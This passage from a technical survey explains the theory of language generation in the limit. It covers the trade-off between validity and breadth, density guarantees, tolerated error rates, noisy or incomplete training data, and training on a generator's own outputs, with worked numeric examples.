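Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their generator can draw its outputs from an ever smaller part of K as it becomes valid. For example, suppose the first candidate is the set of all positive integers, and the later candidates, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each contain the numbers from 1 to 2n and all multiples of 2ⁿ. Suppose also that K is the first candidate and the adversary lists its members in order. After 20 examples, the last critical language is the one with n = 10, so the generator takes its new strings from the multiples of 1,024. After 40 examples, it takes them from the multiples of 1,048,576. Its outputs are all valid, but they come from a share of K that shrinks towards zero.

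Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this loss of breadth to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether every generator must give up breadth to become valid.

### Exact breadth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues study generators that are probability distributions. The generator trains on n random examples from a distribution D, which gives every string in K a positive probability and every other string zero. They define two goals in terms of the generator's support, the set of strings it can output:

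- **Validity:** the chance that the support contains only unseen strings of K tends to 1 as n grows.
- **Breadth:** the chance that the support contains all the unseen strings of K tends to 1 as n grows.

A generator with both full breadth and validity must eventually be able to output every unseen string of K and nothing else. If K is the multiples of 4 and the examples are 4, 8 and 20, its possible outputs must be 12, 16, 24, 28 and so on. It lacks breadth if it can never output 24, and it is not valid if it can output 6.

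Like the one-sided guarantee, breadth in this sense doesn't restrict how often the generator outputs each string. The rule against repeating training examples also makes no difference here, because an engineer can enforce it by discarding any repeated example and sampling again.

The definitions follow the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure used in research on GANs. It averages the logarithm of D(x)/G(x) over strings x drawn from D, where G(x) is the generator's probability of x. If there is a valid string that the generator can never output, the ratio for that string is infinite, and so is the divergence. With D and G swapped, the divergence is infinite if the generator can output an invalid string.

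### From a broad generator to the name of K

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a collection is not identifiable in the limit, no generator with a decidable support achieves both validity and breadth on it. A generator's support is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether the generator can output a given string. If the collection is identifiable, a generator can achieve both by selecting a candidate and drawing random strings from the universe until one belongs to that candidate.

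It may seem surprising that full breadth is as hard as naming K. The outputs of a broad and valid generator are only more valid strings, and a learner in the limit sees every valid string anyway. The proof relies on the strings that the generator cannot output. For the version in which an adversary lists K, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that, whichever candidate is K, some generator's support eventually equals the unseen strings of K.
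2. At step t, a learner trains this generator on the examples so far and looks at the first t strings of the universe. It labels a string valid if the string is among the examples or in the support, and invalid otherwise.
3. The learner names the first candidate on the list that agrees with all t labels.
4. From some step onward, all the labels are correct. Every other language listed before K differs from K on some string, so the labels eventually rule it out. K always agrees with correct labels, so the learner names K from then on.

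The learner would therefore identify a collection that no learner can identify, which is a contradiction.

Suppose K is one of four sets: all integers, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4 or the multiples of 5. If K is the multiples of 4, no positive example can rule out "all integers" or "multiples of 2", because both contain K. But a valid generator with full breadth can't output 1 or 2, and knowing this rules out both sets. This causes no contradiction because a finite collection can be identified from positive examples anyway. If the collection instead contained the set of all integers and every set of the form "all integers from −s up", the same procedure would identify K from positive examples, which Gold proved impossible.

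Steps 3 and 4 are Gold's method for learning from labelled examples, which works for every countable collection. The conflict therefore disappears if the learner receives negative examples.

### Which generators have a decidable support

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. To check whether a model with single-character tokens can output "cat", one can compute the probability of "c", then of "a" after "c", then of "t" after "ca", and then of stopping after "cat". The model can output "cat" exactly when none of these probabilities is zero.

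The same check works if the sampling method discards unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. If k is 2 and "a" is the third most probable letter after "c", the model can never output "cat".

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to any system that generates text token by token, provided its computation for each token always ends. The system may even call other models or run code. It can use only a limited number of random bits per token, so a checker can try every combination, which is about a million for 20 bits. The theorem requires only that a checking algorithm exist, and the developer doesn't have to use it.

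The condition excludes some generators whose search has no fixed limit. One such generator picks a random computer program and a random number of steps, with no upper bound on the program's length or the number of steps. It runs the program for that many steps, outputs the program's text if the program has halted, and otherwise starts again. It can output a program's text if and only if that program eventually halts. Deciding the generator's support would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

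Without truncation such as top-k sampling, a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so its support contains every string. The model therefore has full breadth but fails the validity test unless K is the set of all strings. For such a model, the theorem adds little, and the error rate is more informative than the support.

### How quickly validity and breadth improve with data

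When a generator doesn't need breadth, its chance of error can fall exponentially with the number of random examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that for every countable collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator has a chance of error of at most C·e^(−cn) after n examples, where the positive constants C and c depend on K and D.

The generator is correct once it has enough examples, including certain strings that rule out the wrong candidates listed before K. Suppose K is the multiples of 5, fourth on the list above, and a tenth of the examples are odd multiples of 5. Any one of these rules out the multiples of 2 and of 4. The chance that 100 examples include none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and with 200 examples it is less than 1 in a billion. If only one example in a million is an odd multiple of 5, the chance still falls exponentially with the number of examples, but reaching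 1 in 38,000 takes more than ten million of them.

No generator can do better than an exponential rate on a collection where one example is not enough to generate safely, because all n examples may be the same string, and the chance of this falls only exponentially with n.

On identifiable collections, a generator can achieve both validity and breadth at a nearly exponential rate, such as e^(−n/log n). On all other collections, no generator with a decidable support achieves both at any rate, because each has some K and D for which its chance of failure does not tend to zero.

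Some tasks that are impossible against an adversary become possible with random data, so the impossibility for random data requires a separate proof. Kalavasis and colleagues again turn the generator into a learner that names K. Building on a 1988 result by Angluin, they then show that random examples don't make naming K possible. For a non-identifiable collection and any learner, there are some K and D for which the learner names a wrong language infinitely often with probability at least 1/3.

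Suppose a learner nevertheless had a chance of error that settled at 40%. We could split the examples into 101 batches, run the learner on each and take a majority vote. The vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time, and with 1,001 batches less than once in a billion. With more data, the chance of error would fall so fast that its sum over all n would be finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the learner would then almost surely make only finitely many errors, which contradicts the bound of 1/3.

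### Exhaustive generation

Charikar and Pabbaraju independently proposed a weaker form of breadth that gives the generator credit for its past outputs. They imagine that the examples stop at some step and the generator continues alone forever. In exhaustive generation, from some step onward, two things must hold whenever the examples stop:

- The generator would output only finitely many invalid strings from then on.
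- The examples, the generator's earlier outputs and its future outputs would together cover K.

Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no generator, whether or not its support is decidable, can do this for the collection containing the set of all integers and the sets "all integers from −s up". The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator would output only finitely many negative numbers if it saw no more examples. This must happen eventually because K might be "all integers from 0 up". The adversary then lists −1 and continues upward until the generator would output only finitely many numbers below −1, then lists −2, and so on.

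The adversary eventually lists every integer, so K is the set of all integers. But at each switch, the generator would output only finitely many numbers below some point. There are also only finitely many examples and earlier outputs, so infinitely many negative integers would remain uncovered.

Randomness doesn't help much. If each of the two requirements held with probability 51% at a switch, both would hold at least 2% of the time, but for this collection they can never both hold.

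A valid generator with exact breadth is also exhaustive, so this result answered a question that Kalavasis and colleagues had left open. It shows that even a generator with an undecidable support cannot achieve both validity and breadth on every countable collection.

Exhaustive generation is possible for some collections that no learner can identify. One such collection consists of the set of all positive integers and every set that omits exactly one of them. A generator can ignore the examples and output 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the target language K omits 7, the generator makes one mistake at step 7 and none afterwards, and its past and future outputs cover all of K.

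Charikar and Pabbaraju show that a countable collection allows exhaustive generation exactly when it meets a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Under Angluin's condition, no smaller candidate inside L may contain L's whole tell-tale. The weaker condition allows this if the smaller candidate lacks only finitely many strings of L. The two collections differ because the sets that omit one integer meet the weaker condition, while the sets "all integers from −s up" don't, since each lacks infinitely many integers.

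Charikar and Pabbaraju show that the condition is sufficient by modifying Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator. Once K is critical and its weak tell-tale has appeared, the last critical language contains only strings from K and is missing at most finitely many of them. The modified generator takes the union of this language and every earlier critical language that differs from it by finitely many strings. K is one of these languages, so the union contains all of K and only finitely many invalid strings.

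For example, suppose the list starts with the set of all positive integers, followed by the set that omits only 1, the set that omits only 2, and so on. After the examples 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, the last critical language is the set that omits 4. The modified generator puts 4 back because the set of all positive integers is also critical. If K omits 4, then 4 is the only invalid string.

### Missing a few strings, or coming closest to K

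In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues also consider two ways of relaxing exact breadth:

- **Approximate breadth:** the support must eventually lie inside K and miss only finitely many of its strings.
- **Unambiguous generation:** the support must eventually disagree with K on fewer strings than with any other candidate. Both invalid strings and missing strings count as disagreements.

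Suppose the candidates are the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and K is the even numbers. A support containing 1 and every even number except 2, 6 and 10 differs from K on four strings and from the multiples of 4 on infinitely many. It therefore passes the test for unambiguous generation, even though it contains the invalid string 1.

Neither relaxation helps on a non-identifiable collection if the generator has a decidable support and is stable, meaning that its support eventually stops changing. Kalavasis and colleagues see stability as a rough model of training methods that reduce changes over time, such as early stopping. If a generator may repeat training examples, validity and exact breadth together imply stability, because the support must equal K from some point on.

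For approximate breadth, the proof needs one more step. Once the support has settled, the finite set of valid strings it lacks is also fixed, and the adversary must eventually list them all. From then on, the support and the examples together make up exactly K, and the learner from the earlier proof can identify K. If the support kept changing, the set of missing strings could change too, and at every step some of them might still be unlisted.

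Unambiguous generation can be as strict as exact breadth. Suppose K is the set of all positive integers and each other candidate omits one integer. If the support lacks 9, it is closer to the set that omits only 9 than to K. The same argument applies to every other positive integer, so the support must contain them all.

### What happens without decidability or stability

In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) dropped the decidability condition and worked out what difference stability makes. For countable collections, they found the following conditions necessary and sufficient.

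| Goal | Any generator | Stable generator |
|---|---|---|
| Validity with exact breadth | Angluin's condition | Angluin's condition |
| Unambiguous generation | Angluin's condition | Angluin's condition |
| Approximate breadth | weak condition | Angluin's condition |

On the collection of sets that omit at most one positive integer, an unstable generator can achieve approximate breadth but a stable one cannot. The unstable generator can output every number larger than any seen so far, which misses only finitely many strings of K. A stable generator must eventually keep its output set fixed, and no such generator can guarantee even that this set is infinite and contains only valid strings.

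Exact breadth is impossible on this collection even for unstable generators, and the proof doesn't need to test the support. The adversary withholds 1 and lists 2, 3, 4 and so on, until the support is exactly the unseen numbers other than 1. It then lists 1, withholds a larger number, say 100, and lists other numbers until the support is exactly the unseen numbers other than 100. By repeating this, it eventually lists every positive integer. So K is the set of all positive integers, but the support lacks a valid unseen number infinitely often.

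Kalavasis and colleagues generalise this argument to any goal that a generator can't meet for two different candidates at once. One such goal requires only that a generator eventually score strictly better on K than on every other candidate, by some measure such as hallucination rate. This is also impossible on every non-identifiable collection.

Allowing finitely many invalid strings helps a stable generator more than allowing finitely many omissions. On the same collection, a generator that always outputs all positive integers is stable, omits no valid strings and includes at most one invalid string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the weak condition is sufficient for a stable generator that covers all of K and includes at most finitely many invalid strings.

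They also state that stable exhaustive generation requires Angluin's full condition. This is true under Charikar and Pabbaraju's original definition, which allowed no invalid strings after some point, but not under the revised definition above, because the generator that always offers all positive integers meets the revised definition.

If Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator is changed to output all the unseen strings of the last critical language instead of one, it loses breadth only when it has to. If K has a tell-tale in Angluin's sense and the tell-tale has appeared, no consistent candidate is a proper subset of K. The last critical language is a subset of K, so it must be K, and the generator has exact breadth. Under the weak condition, the last critical language misses at most finitely many strings of K. If neither condition holds, the generator is still valid in the limit. The generator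 need not be told which case applies, but this version requires a way to determine whether one candidate is a subset of another.

All these forms of breadth allow at most finitely many omissions. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) is part of later work on how much breadth a generator can guarantee in addition to eventual validity. Some of the goals in this work allow infinitely many omissions.

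### Could real language be an identifiable case?

One objection is that the possible human languages, or the possible sets of facts, may form an identifiable collection. Angluin showed in 1979 that even an infinite collection, the pattern languages, is identifiable. Each pattern language contains all the strings that fit a template such as "X and X", where the same text replaces both Xs.

Every finite collection is identifiable too. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(16 billion) settings, so its possible supports form a finite collection. If K is one of these supports, a learner can achieve validity and exact breadth in the limit.

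But this may take an impractical number of examples, even with only two candidates, such as the set of all integers and the set of even numbers. Suppose K is the set of all integers, but only one example in a trillion is odd. After a billion examples, there is a 99.9% chance that the learner has seen no odd number and still can't tell which candidate is K.

The argument from finite networks also assumes that K is the support of one of the network's settings. A network's limited memory restricts what it can represent, but not which sets of statements might be true.

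Even a simple collection can be non-identifiable. Exact breadth is impossible when a rule has at most one unknown exception among infinitely many cases, as with the set of all integers when at most one is missing. The regular languages fail even the weak condition, although they are much simpler than human languages. Any collection that includes all of them also fails, because adding candidates cannot give a language a tell-tale it lacked. This rules out exact and approximate breadth for the collection of all context-free languages, for example.

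A narrower list of possible human grammars might still be identifiable. Identifiability depends on the whole list, not on how simple K is. In the example with multiples of 2ⁿ, K is the set of all positive integers, but the generator loses breadth because it can't rule out the smaller candidates.

Whether a generator can achieve both full breadth and validity also depends on what counts as valid. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) applies the theory to mathematics and distinguishes a known formal language from an unknown set of valuable statements inside it. A generator can't identify the valuable statements from the language's rules alone, and Angluin's condition again determines whether it can eventually produce every unseen valuable statement and nothing else.

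## Relaxing the requirements: partial coverage, tolerated errors and faulty training text

A generator that may miss infinitely many strings of K can still cover a fixed share of K, such as half. Some theorists also let the generator keep making errors as long as they are rare. Others let the adversary list invalid strings, withhold valid ones or feed the generator its own outputs.

### Density

In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings of K in a fixed order and ask what share of the first N the generator ever outputs. If this share approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the density of the outputs in K. For example, the multiples of 4 have density 1/2 in the even numbers and 1/4 in the positive integers.

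The share may also keep fluctuating. The lower density is then the lowest level that it keeps approaching, and the upper density is the highest. Suppose the outputs are the numbers from 2! to 3!, from 4! to 5!, from 6! to 7! and so on. They make up about 88% of the numbers up to 7! (5,040) but only 11% of those up to 8! (40,320). The swings widen toward 0% and 100%, so the lower density is 0 and the upper density is 1.

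Density depends on the order in which strings are listed. In increasing order, the multiples of 4 have density 1/2 among the even numbers. If we list three multiples of 4 before each of the other even numbers, their density rises to 3/4. The order should therefore put important strings first. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) covers generators that handle several orders at once.

No generator can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows K. The generator gets credit only for strings that it outputs before the adversary lists them. At each step, the adversary can list the first string of K that neither side has used, so for every N it gets at least half of the first N strings.

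In 2025, Kleinberg and Wei proved that every countable collection has an eventually valid generator with a lower density of at least 1/8. Later that year, their paper *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* raised this to 1/2, the best possible value. The theorem assumes that the adversary lists all of K and nothing else, in any order. The guarantee does not cover the other half of K, and there is still no bound on when the generator becomes valid.

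### How a generator keeps its breadth

The outputs of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can have a density of zero, as a small change to the earlier example with multiples of 2ⁿ shows. In this version, candidate n contains the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 2ⁿ. K is again the set of all positive integers and comes first on the list, and the adversary lists 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. Once the adversary has reached n, the last critical language is candidate n, and the generator outputs 2ⁿ. Its outputs are therefore the powers of 2, only 19 of which are below a million.

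The generator can do better by sometimes moving back up the chain of critical languages. Whenever an example rules out its current language, it could output the smallest number that neither side has used. If K is one of the numbered candidates, examples rule out the current language only finitely many times, so the generator still becomes valid. If K is the set of all positive integers, every new number from 3 onward does so, and the outputs eventually include every number above 3. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for every countable collection, a generator can name K itself infinitely often while naming languages not contained in K only finitely many times.

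These densities count everything that the generator outputs over an endless run. The strings it could output at any one moment may be a much smaller share of K. Suppose a generator for the same collection names a set of strings at each step. The adversary can list members of candidate 10 until the generator's set lies inside that candidate, which must happen eventually because candidate 10 might be K. The set then has a density of at most 1/1,024 in the positive integers. The adversary can next switch to a later candidate that contains everything listed so far, and repeat. It eventually lists every positive integer, so K is the first candidate, but the generator's sets shrink towards density zero during the process.

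For such collections, the best a generator can do is alternate forever between sets that cover all of K and sets that cover almost none of it. Once developers stop training a model, it corresponds to one of these sets, so a density of 1/2 over the whole run doesn't guarantee that the model covers much of K.

### Sparse holes

A generator with high density can still leave long gaps. Suppose it outputs every positive integer except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …. It misses only about 200 of the first million numbers and its lower density is 1, but the gaps get longer without limit.

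In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) use a stricter measure, the lower Banach density, which considers every long stretch of K, not only those that start at the beginning. This density is zero in the example. The measure is motivated by embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, with similar texts close together. A "sparse hole" is a large region with many valid strings but few outputs, and could correspond to a topic or style that the generator rarely produces.

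For some countable collections, every eventually valid generator leaves arbitrarily long stretches of the language sparsely covered. Kleinberg and Wei also give a condition under which a generator can cover the full 1/2 of every long stretch. The condition is defined by removing candidates in rounds. Each round removes every candidate that has a tell-tale, the finite set of strings in Angluin's condition, relative to the candidates still on the list. Some candidates may gain tell-tales as the list gets shorter. The condition holds if no candidates remain after a finite number of rounds.

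Two rounds are enough for the collection that contains the set of all positive integers and every set that omits exactly one of them. The first round removes all the sets that omit a number, since none of them contains another candidate and so each has a tell-tale. The set of all positive integers is then the only candidate left, so it has a tell-tale too. Exact breadth is impossible for this collection, but a generator can cover half of every long stretch.

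*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* gives the exact optimum when the strings lie along a line. The optimum depends on K and can take any value from 0 to 1/2, and a single generator achieves it for every candidate. The formula for the optimum uses chains of ever smaller candidates, starting from K. Each chain divides K into layers, and each layer contains the strings that are in one candidate but not in the next.

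The generator can be sure that a layer's strings are valid only after the adversary lists one of them, which rules out the smaller candidate. The adversary therefore gets the first string of each layer in a given stretch, and the generator gets at most half of the layer, rounded down. If a stretch of nine strings divides into three layers of three, the generator gets three strings, and if each string is in a separate layer, it gets none.

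Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the stretches become boxes. Even a generator that knows K can fail on long, thin boxes, so Kleinberg and Wei exclude boxes that contain too few strings of K for their volume. In two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible on one target may have to do worse on another, so the designer has to decide which targets matter most.

### Errors at a limited rate

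All the generators discussed so far eventually stop making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* allows infinitely many errors, as long as they make up at most a fraction β of the outputs in the limit. The adversary must list a new string at every step, because otherwise it could raise the error rate by withholding new information.

Countable collections don't need this relaxation, since they all have generators that make only finitely many errors. But it makes generation possible for some uncountable collections. One example uses an infinite tree in which every node has two branches and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. Once the adversary lists a string from a node, the generator can safely output the node's other strings. After the adversary has listed them all, the generator has to guess the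 next branch, and the adversary can take the other one.

The adversary can therefore force an error at every node. But each node holds more strings than the one before, so errors become rarer. After 100 nodes, the generator has made at most 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or 2%. After 1,000 nodes, the rate is at most 0.2%. The collection is generable with an error rate that tends to zero, but not with finitely many errors.

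Similar trees produce a strict hierarchy of error rates. For every rate β above zero, some collection is generable with error rate β but not with any lower rate. For a rate of 30%, each language contains ten strings from every node on its path, of which eight are fixed and the other two can be any of twenty others. The adversary lists the eight fixed strings first. After each of the first seven, the generator can safely output another fixed string. After the eighth, ninth and tenth, it has to guess, and the adversary can make each guess wrong. The earlier collection of all infinite sets of positive integers is at the top of the hierarchy, with an error rate of 100%.

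### Bounding errors after finitely many steps

An error rate of zero in the limit does not bound the number of errors in the first million outputs. Suppose K can be any set formed by removing finitely many numbers from the positive integers. There are countably many such sets, so some generator eventually makes no errors, whichever one K is. But an adversary can always list numbers that the generator has not output. After a million outputs, K may still be a set that omits all of them, in which case every output was an error.

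*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) requires the number of errors in the first T steps to grow more slowly than T, even for the worst choice of target language K and examples. This is possible for some collections that are not generable in the limit. In the paper's example, the strings are divided into blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and K may omit at most one string from each block. A generator that outputs different strings from one large block makes at most one error there, but it eventually runs out of strings and has to move to another block, where it may make another.

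If each block is twice as long as the one before, the generator uses 20 blocks in the first million steps and so makes at most 20 errors. An adversary can force an error in every new block, so the generator may never stop making errors.

Li and colleagues also connect this requirement to prediction. Suppose a learner must predict whether each string in a series is valid, and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. The Littlestone dimension d of a collection is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best such learner. If d is finite, some generator makes at most a constant times d·log(1 + T/d) errors in T steps. For d = 10 and a million steps, the formula gives about 170, before the constant. The generator needs no feedback on its outputs. However, d is infinite for many collections, including the one in which K may omit any finite set.

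### Do permitted errors increase breadth?

In the standard game, allowing errors often doesn't increase the density a generator can achieve. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* describes a collection that can be generated with finitely many errors, but only with density zero, and no permitted error rate raises that density. More generally, for every density α from 0 to 1/2 and every error rate β above zero, there is a collection on which α is the highest possible density and β is the lowest possible error rate, so neither can be improved by relaxing the other.

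*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that errors can help when the adversary permanently withholds some strings of K. The paper measures precision, the share of outputs that are valid, and recall, which is essentially the density of the outputs in K. A generator can make infinitely many errors and still have a precision of 1, as long as the share of errors tends to zero. If the adversary lists all of K, the best guaranteed recall is 1/2 with or without such errors.

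| Share of K that the adversary lists | Recall guarantee with finitely many errors | Strauss and colleagues' guarantee with infinitely many rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 30% |

The table assumes that the listed strings have a well-defined density in K. The last column gives the higher guarantee when the adversary lists less than two thirds of K.

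A simple strategy shows where the 99% comes from. At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the generator outputs the first string in the universe that neither side has used, whether or not it seems valid. At all other steps, it acts as an ordinary eventually valid generator. The guesses make up a vanishing share of its outputs, but over an endless run they reach every string that the adversary never lists. This is extremely slow, with only 20 guesses in the first million steps and the hundredth after more than 10²⁹ steps.

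The recall ceiling of 1/2 also depends on the rule that outputs must be new. Strauss and colleagues show that a generator can achieve precision and recall of 1 if the adversary lists all of K and any fixed share of the outputs, such as 1%, may be repeats, because the generator can use those repeats to copy the adversary's examples.

### Deadlines

In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) count a string only if the generator outputs it by a deadline, such as step i² for the i-th string of K. They prove that for some collections, every eventually valid generator has lower density zero under this rule, however generous the deadlines.

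To see why, suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and, for each j, the set containing the numbers from 1 to j and all powers of 2. The adversary lists the members of the candidate with j = 1,000 for so long that the deadlines for the first trillion numbers pass. This candidate contains only 1,030 of those numbers. An eventually valid generator makes only finitely many errors if K is this candidate, so if the adversary continues long enough, the generator will have missed almost all the deadlines that have passed. The adversary then repeats the process with larger and larger j. It eventually lists every positive integer, so K is the set of all positive integers.

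Deadlines force the generator to output some numbers before it has good evidence that they are valid, whereas without deadlines it could catch up each time the adversary moved on. Ganju and colleagues show that a generator whose error rate tends to zero can achieve a density of 1/2 if the deadlines grow faster than linearly in i. If they grow only linearly, the density can again be zero.

In the long run, the generator has to make roughly as many errors as there are strings due. If the i-th string is due by step i², for example, 1,000 strings are due by step one million. An engineer who wants the important strings early may therefore have to accept errors that continue but become less frequent.

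### Missing valid strings

Training text never contains every valid string. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei let the adversary list any infinite subset of K and withhold the rest forever. Every countable collection still has an eventually valid generator, since non-uniform generators don't need all of K. If the listed strings have lower density α in K, the generator's outputs can have lower density α/2 in K, which is the most any eventually valid generator can guarantee. For example, with 10% of K in the training text, a generator can cover 5% of K.

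However, the generator may no longer be able to name a candidate that lies inside K. Suppose each candidate contains all positive integers except one. If K omits an odd number and the adversary lists only even numbers, the generator can never tell which odd number is missing. No candidate lies inside another, so the generator would have to name K itself, which it can't do.

It can still produce valid strings by intersecting several candidates. After t steps, it can use the numbers that belong to all of the first t candidates on the list. Once K is among these candidates, the intersection lies inside K.

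### Invalid strings in the training text

A generator can also handle a finite number of invalid examples. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) show this in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* by extending the list of candidates. For each candidate, they add every version that differs from it by finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable, and one of the new candidates matches the faulty examples exactly, so the basic generation theorem applies. That candidate contains at most finitely many invalid strings, and once the adversary has listed them all, every new string in it is valid.

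Invalid examples cause more problems when the generator must succeed after a fixed number of examples. Suppose the candidates are again the integers, the multiples of 2, of 4 and of 5, and the examples are 20, 40 and 8. If all three examples are valid, 8 rules out the multiples of 5, and every multiple of 4 is certain to be valid. If one example may be invalid, the multiples of 5 remain possible, and only the multiples of 20 are certain to be valid.

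In *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, Aaron Li and Ian Zhang (2026) describe a collection that has a uniform bound when every example is valid, but doesn't have even a bound that depends on K when one example is invalid. They also show that, for both kinds of bound, any collection that tolerates one invalid example tolerates any fixed finite number. This is not true of generation in the limit, where Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang have shown that for every number i, some collection tolerates i invalid examples but not i + 1. Such a collection must be uncountable, because countable collections tolerate any finite number.

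Mehrotra and colleagues show that every countable collection remains generable with infinitely many invalid examples if their share of all examples tends to zero, even if the adversary also withholds infinitely many valid strings. Because an example that contradicts a candidate may itself be invalid, their generator lowers the candidate's priority whenever too many examples contradict it, instead of eliminating it after one. K loses priority only finitely many times, while the harmful candidates keep losing it.

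A constant share of invalid examples can make generation impossible. Suppose there are 11 candidates, each missing the positive integers that leave a different remainder when divided by 11. The adversary lists every positive integer in order, so the list is the same whichever candidate is K, and about 9% of its examples are invalid. The generator must output numbers with some remainder infinitely often, and if K is the candidate that excludes that remainder, all of those outputs are invalid. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that when at most 10% of examples are invalid, every collection of up to ten candidates is still generable.

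When no candidate fits the examples, the target may be unclear. Li, Raman and Tewari therefore also compare the generator with its training examples. For every candidate, they count the outputs that lie outside it and subtract the number of examples that lie outside it. If the Littlestone dimension d is finite, the difference after T steps is at most √(d·T·log₂(1 + T/d)), up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the bound is about 13,000 for d = 10 and a million steps. If 50,000 examples lie outside a candidate, up to about 63,000 outputs may then lie outside it.

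### Breadth with faulty data

Faulty training text harms breadth more easily than validity. If the text includes finitely many invalid strings or omits finitely many valid ones, a generator can still guarantee the same density over its whole run. Infinitely many invalid strings can reduce that density to zero, even if their share of the examples tends to zero.

Suppose there are two candidates for K, the set of all positive integers and the set of primes. The adversary eventually lists every positive integer, but it lists mostly primes, and other numbers appear more and more rarely. Every example is valid if K is the set of all positive integers, while if K is the set of primes, the other numbers are invalid examples whose share tends to zero. The generator can't distinguish the two cases, so to be valid in both it must eventually output only primes, which have density zero in the positive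 integers.

The adversary can cause this confusion by delaying simple strings like 4 and 6 for as long as it likes. Mehrotra and colleagues also consider an adversary that must present strings in roughly increasing order of difficulty. From some point on, the n-th example, if valid, must be among the first M·n strings of K, where M is a fixed number. A generator can then achieve a density arbitrarily close to 1/(2M), or nearly 1/4 for M = 2, as long as the share of invalid examples tends to zero. They compare this ordering to curriculum learning, in which engineers train a model on easier examples first.

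### Training on the generator's own outputs

Text from language models increasingly appears on the web, where later models may train on it. This can cause a loss of quality known as "model collapse". In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) model the process by letting the adversary list any of the generator's past outputs as an example, even an invalid one. They compare what is possible with and without this "replay".

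| Guarantee | Finite collections | Countable collections | All collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| Non-uniform generation | unaffected | some become impossible | some become impossible |
| Generation in the limit | unaffected | unaffected | some become impossible |
| Naming a candidate inside K in the limit | some become impossible | some become impossible | some become impossible |

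One defence is to ignore any example that matches a past output, much as engineers might use watermarks to remove machine-written text from training data. But if the generator outputs a new string at every step, the adversary could return only those strings. The number of different examples would then grow while the generator learned nothing about K.

For uniform generation, Racca and colleagues solve this by restricting the generator's outputs at the start. For example, the generator could repeat strings it has already seen until it has enough different examples, so replay adds nothing new. For generation in the limit, ignoring past outputs creates another problem, because the adversary can wait to list a valid string until the generator has output it. The generator then can't tell whether that string is evidence about K or just a copy of its own guess.

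Replay has the strongest effect when the generator must name a language contained in K. The adversary may then list any string from any language the generator has named. Racca and colleagues found a collection of four languages for which replay makes the generator's task impossible. In *GenLimitLib*, Shuangping Li and Peng Zhang (2026) reduced the number to three, using languages from Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues' work on generators with bounded memory.

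GenLimitLib is a library of definitions and proofs about generation in the limit, written in the proof-checking language Lean. It covers 299 of 405 selected claims from 30 papers, 82 of them only in part. Building it exposed a gap in a published proof, which Li and Zhang repaired. In tests on five unpublished theorems, an AI model produced a valid Lean proof in 79% of attempts with access to the library and in 48% without it.

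A version of the three-language example with numbers has these candidates:

- the multiples of 4, with 1 and 2
- the multiples of 4, with 1 and 3
- the multiples of 4, with 2 and 3

Without replay, the generator can wait until two of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 appear and then name K. With replay, the adversary begins with 4, which belongs to all three candidates. If the generator names the first candidate, the adversary then lists every multiple of 4, along with 1, 2 and 3.

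If K is the second candidate, 2 is invalid, but the adversary may list it because it belongs to the language that the generator named. If K is the third candidate, 1 is invalid, and the adversary may list it for the same reason. The examples are identical in both cases, so the generator gives the same answers. No candidate is contained in both the second and the third, so the generator fails in at least one of the two cases. By symmetry, naming a different candidate first doesn't help. Unlimited memory doesn't help either.

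Li and Zhang turn this argument into an exact test for finite collections. For every possible first example, the generator needs a safe first candidate to name. To check a candidate, they group the targets that contain the first example by which strings those targets contain outside the named candidate. The choice is safe if, for every group, some candidate lies inside all the targets in it. In the example, the second and third candidates both contain only the number 3 outside the first, so they form a group, and no candidate lies inside both.

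In this example, a generator that only has to output strings can avoid the problem by always choosing a new multiple of 4. All its outputs are then valid, so replaying them cannot introduce an invalid example.

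## Why a calibrated model of valid text makes errors

The theorems on breadth and density describe what a generator can output over an endless run. Other results concern how often a model errs after training on a finite sample. They involve no adversary or list of candidate languages, and they hold even if every training example is true. Most apply to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in text.

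### Facts that appear exactly once

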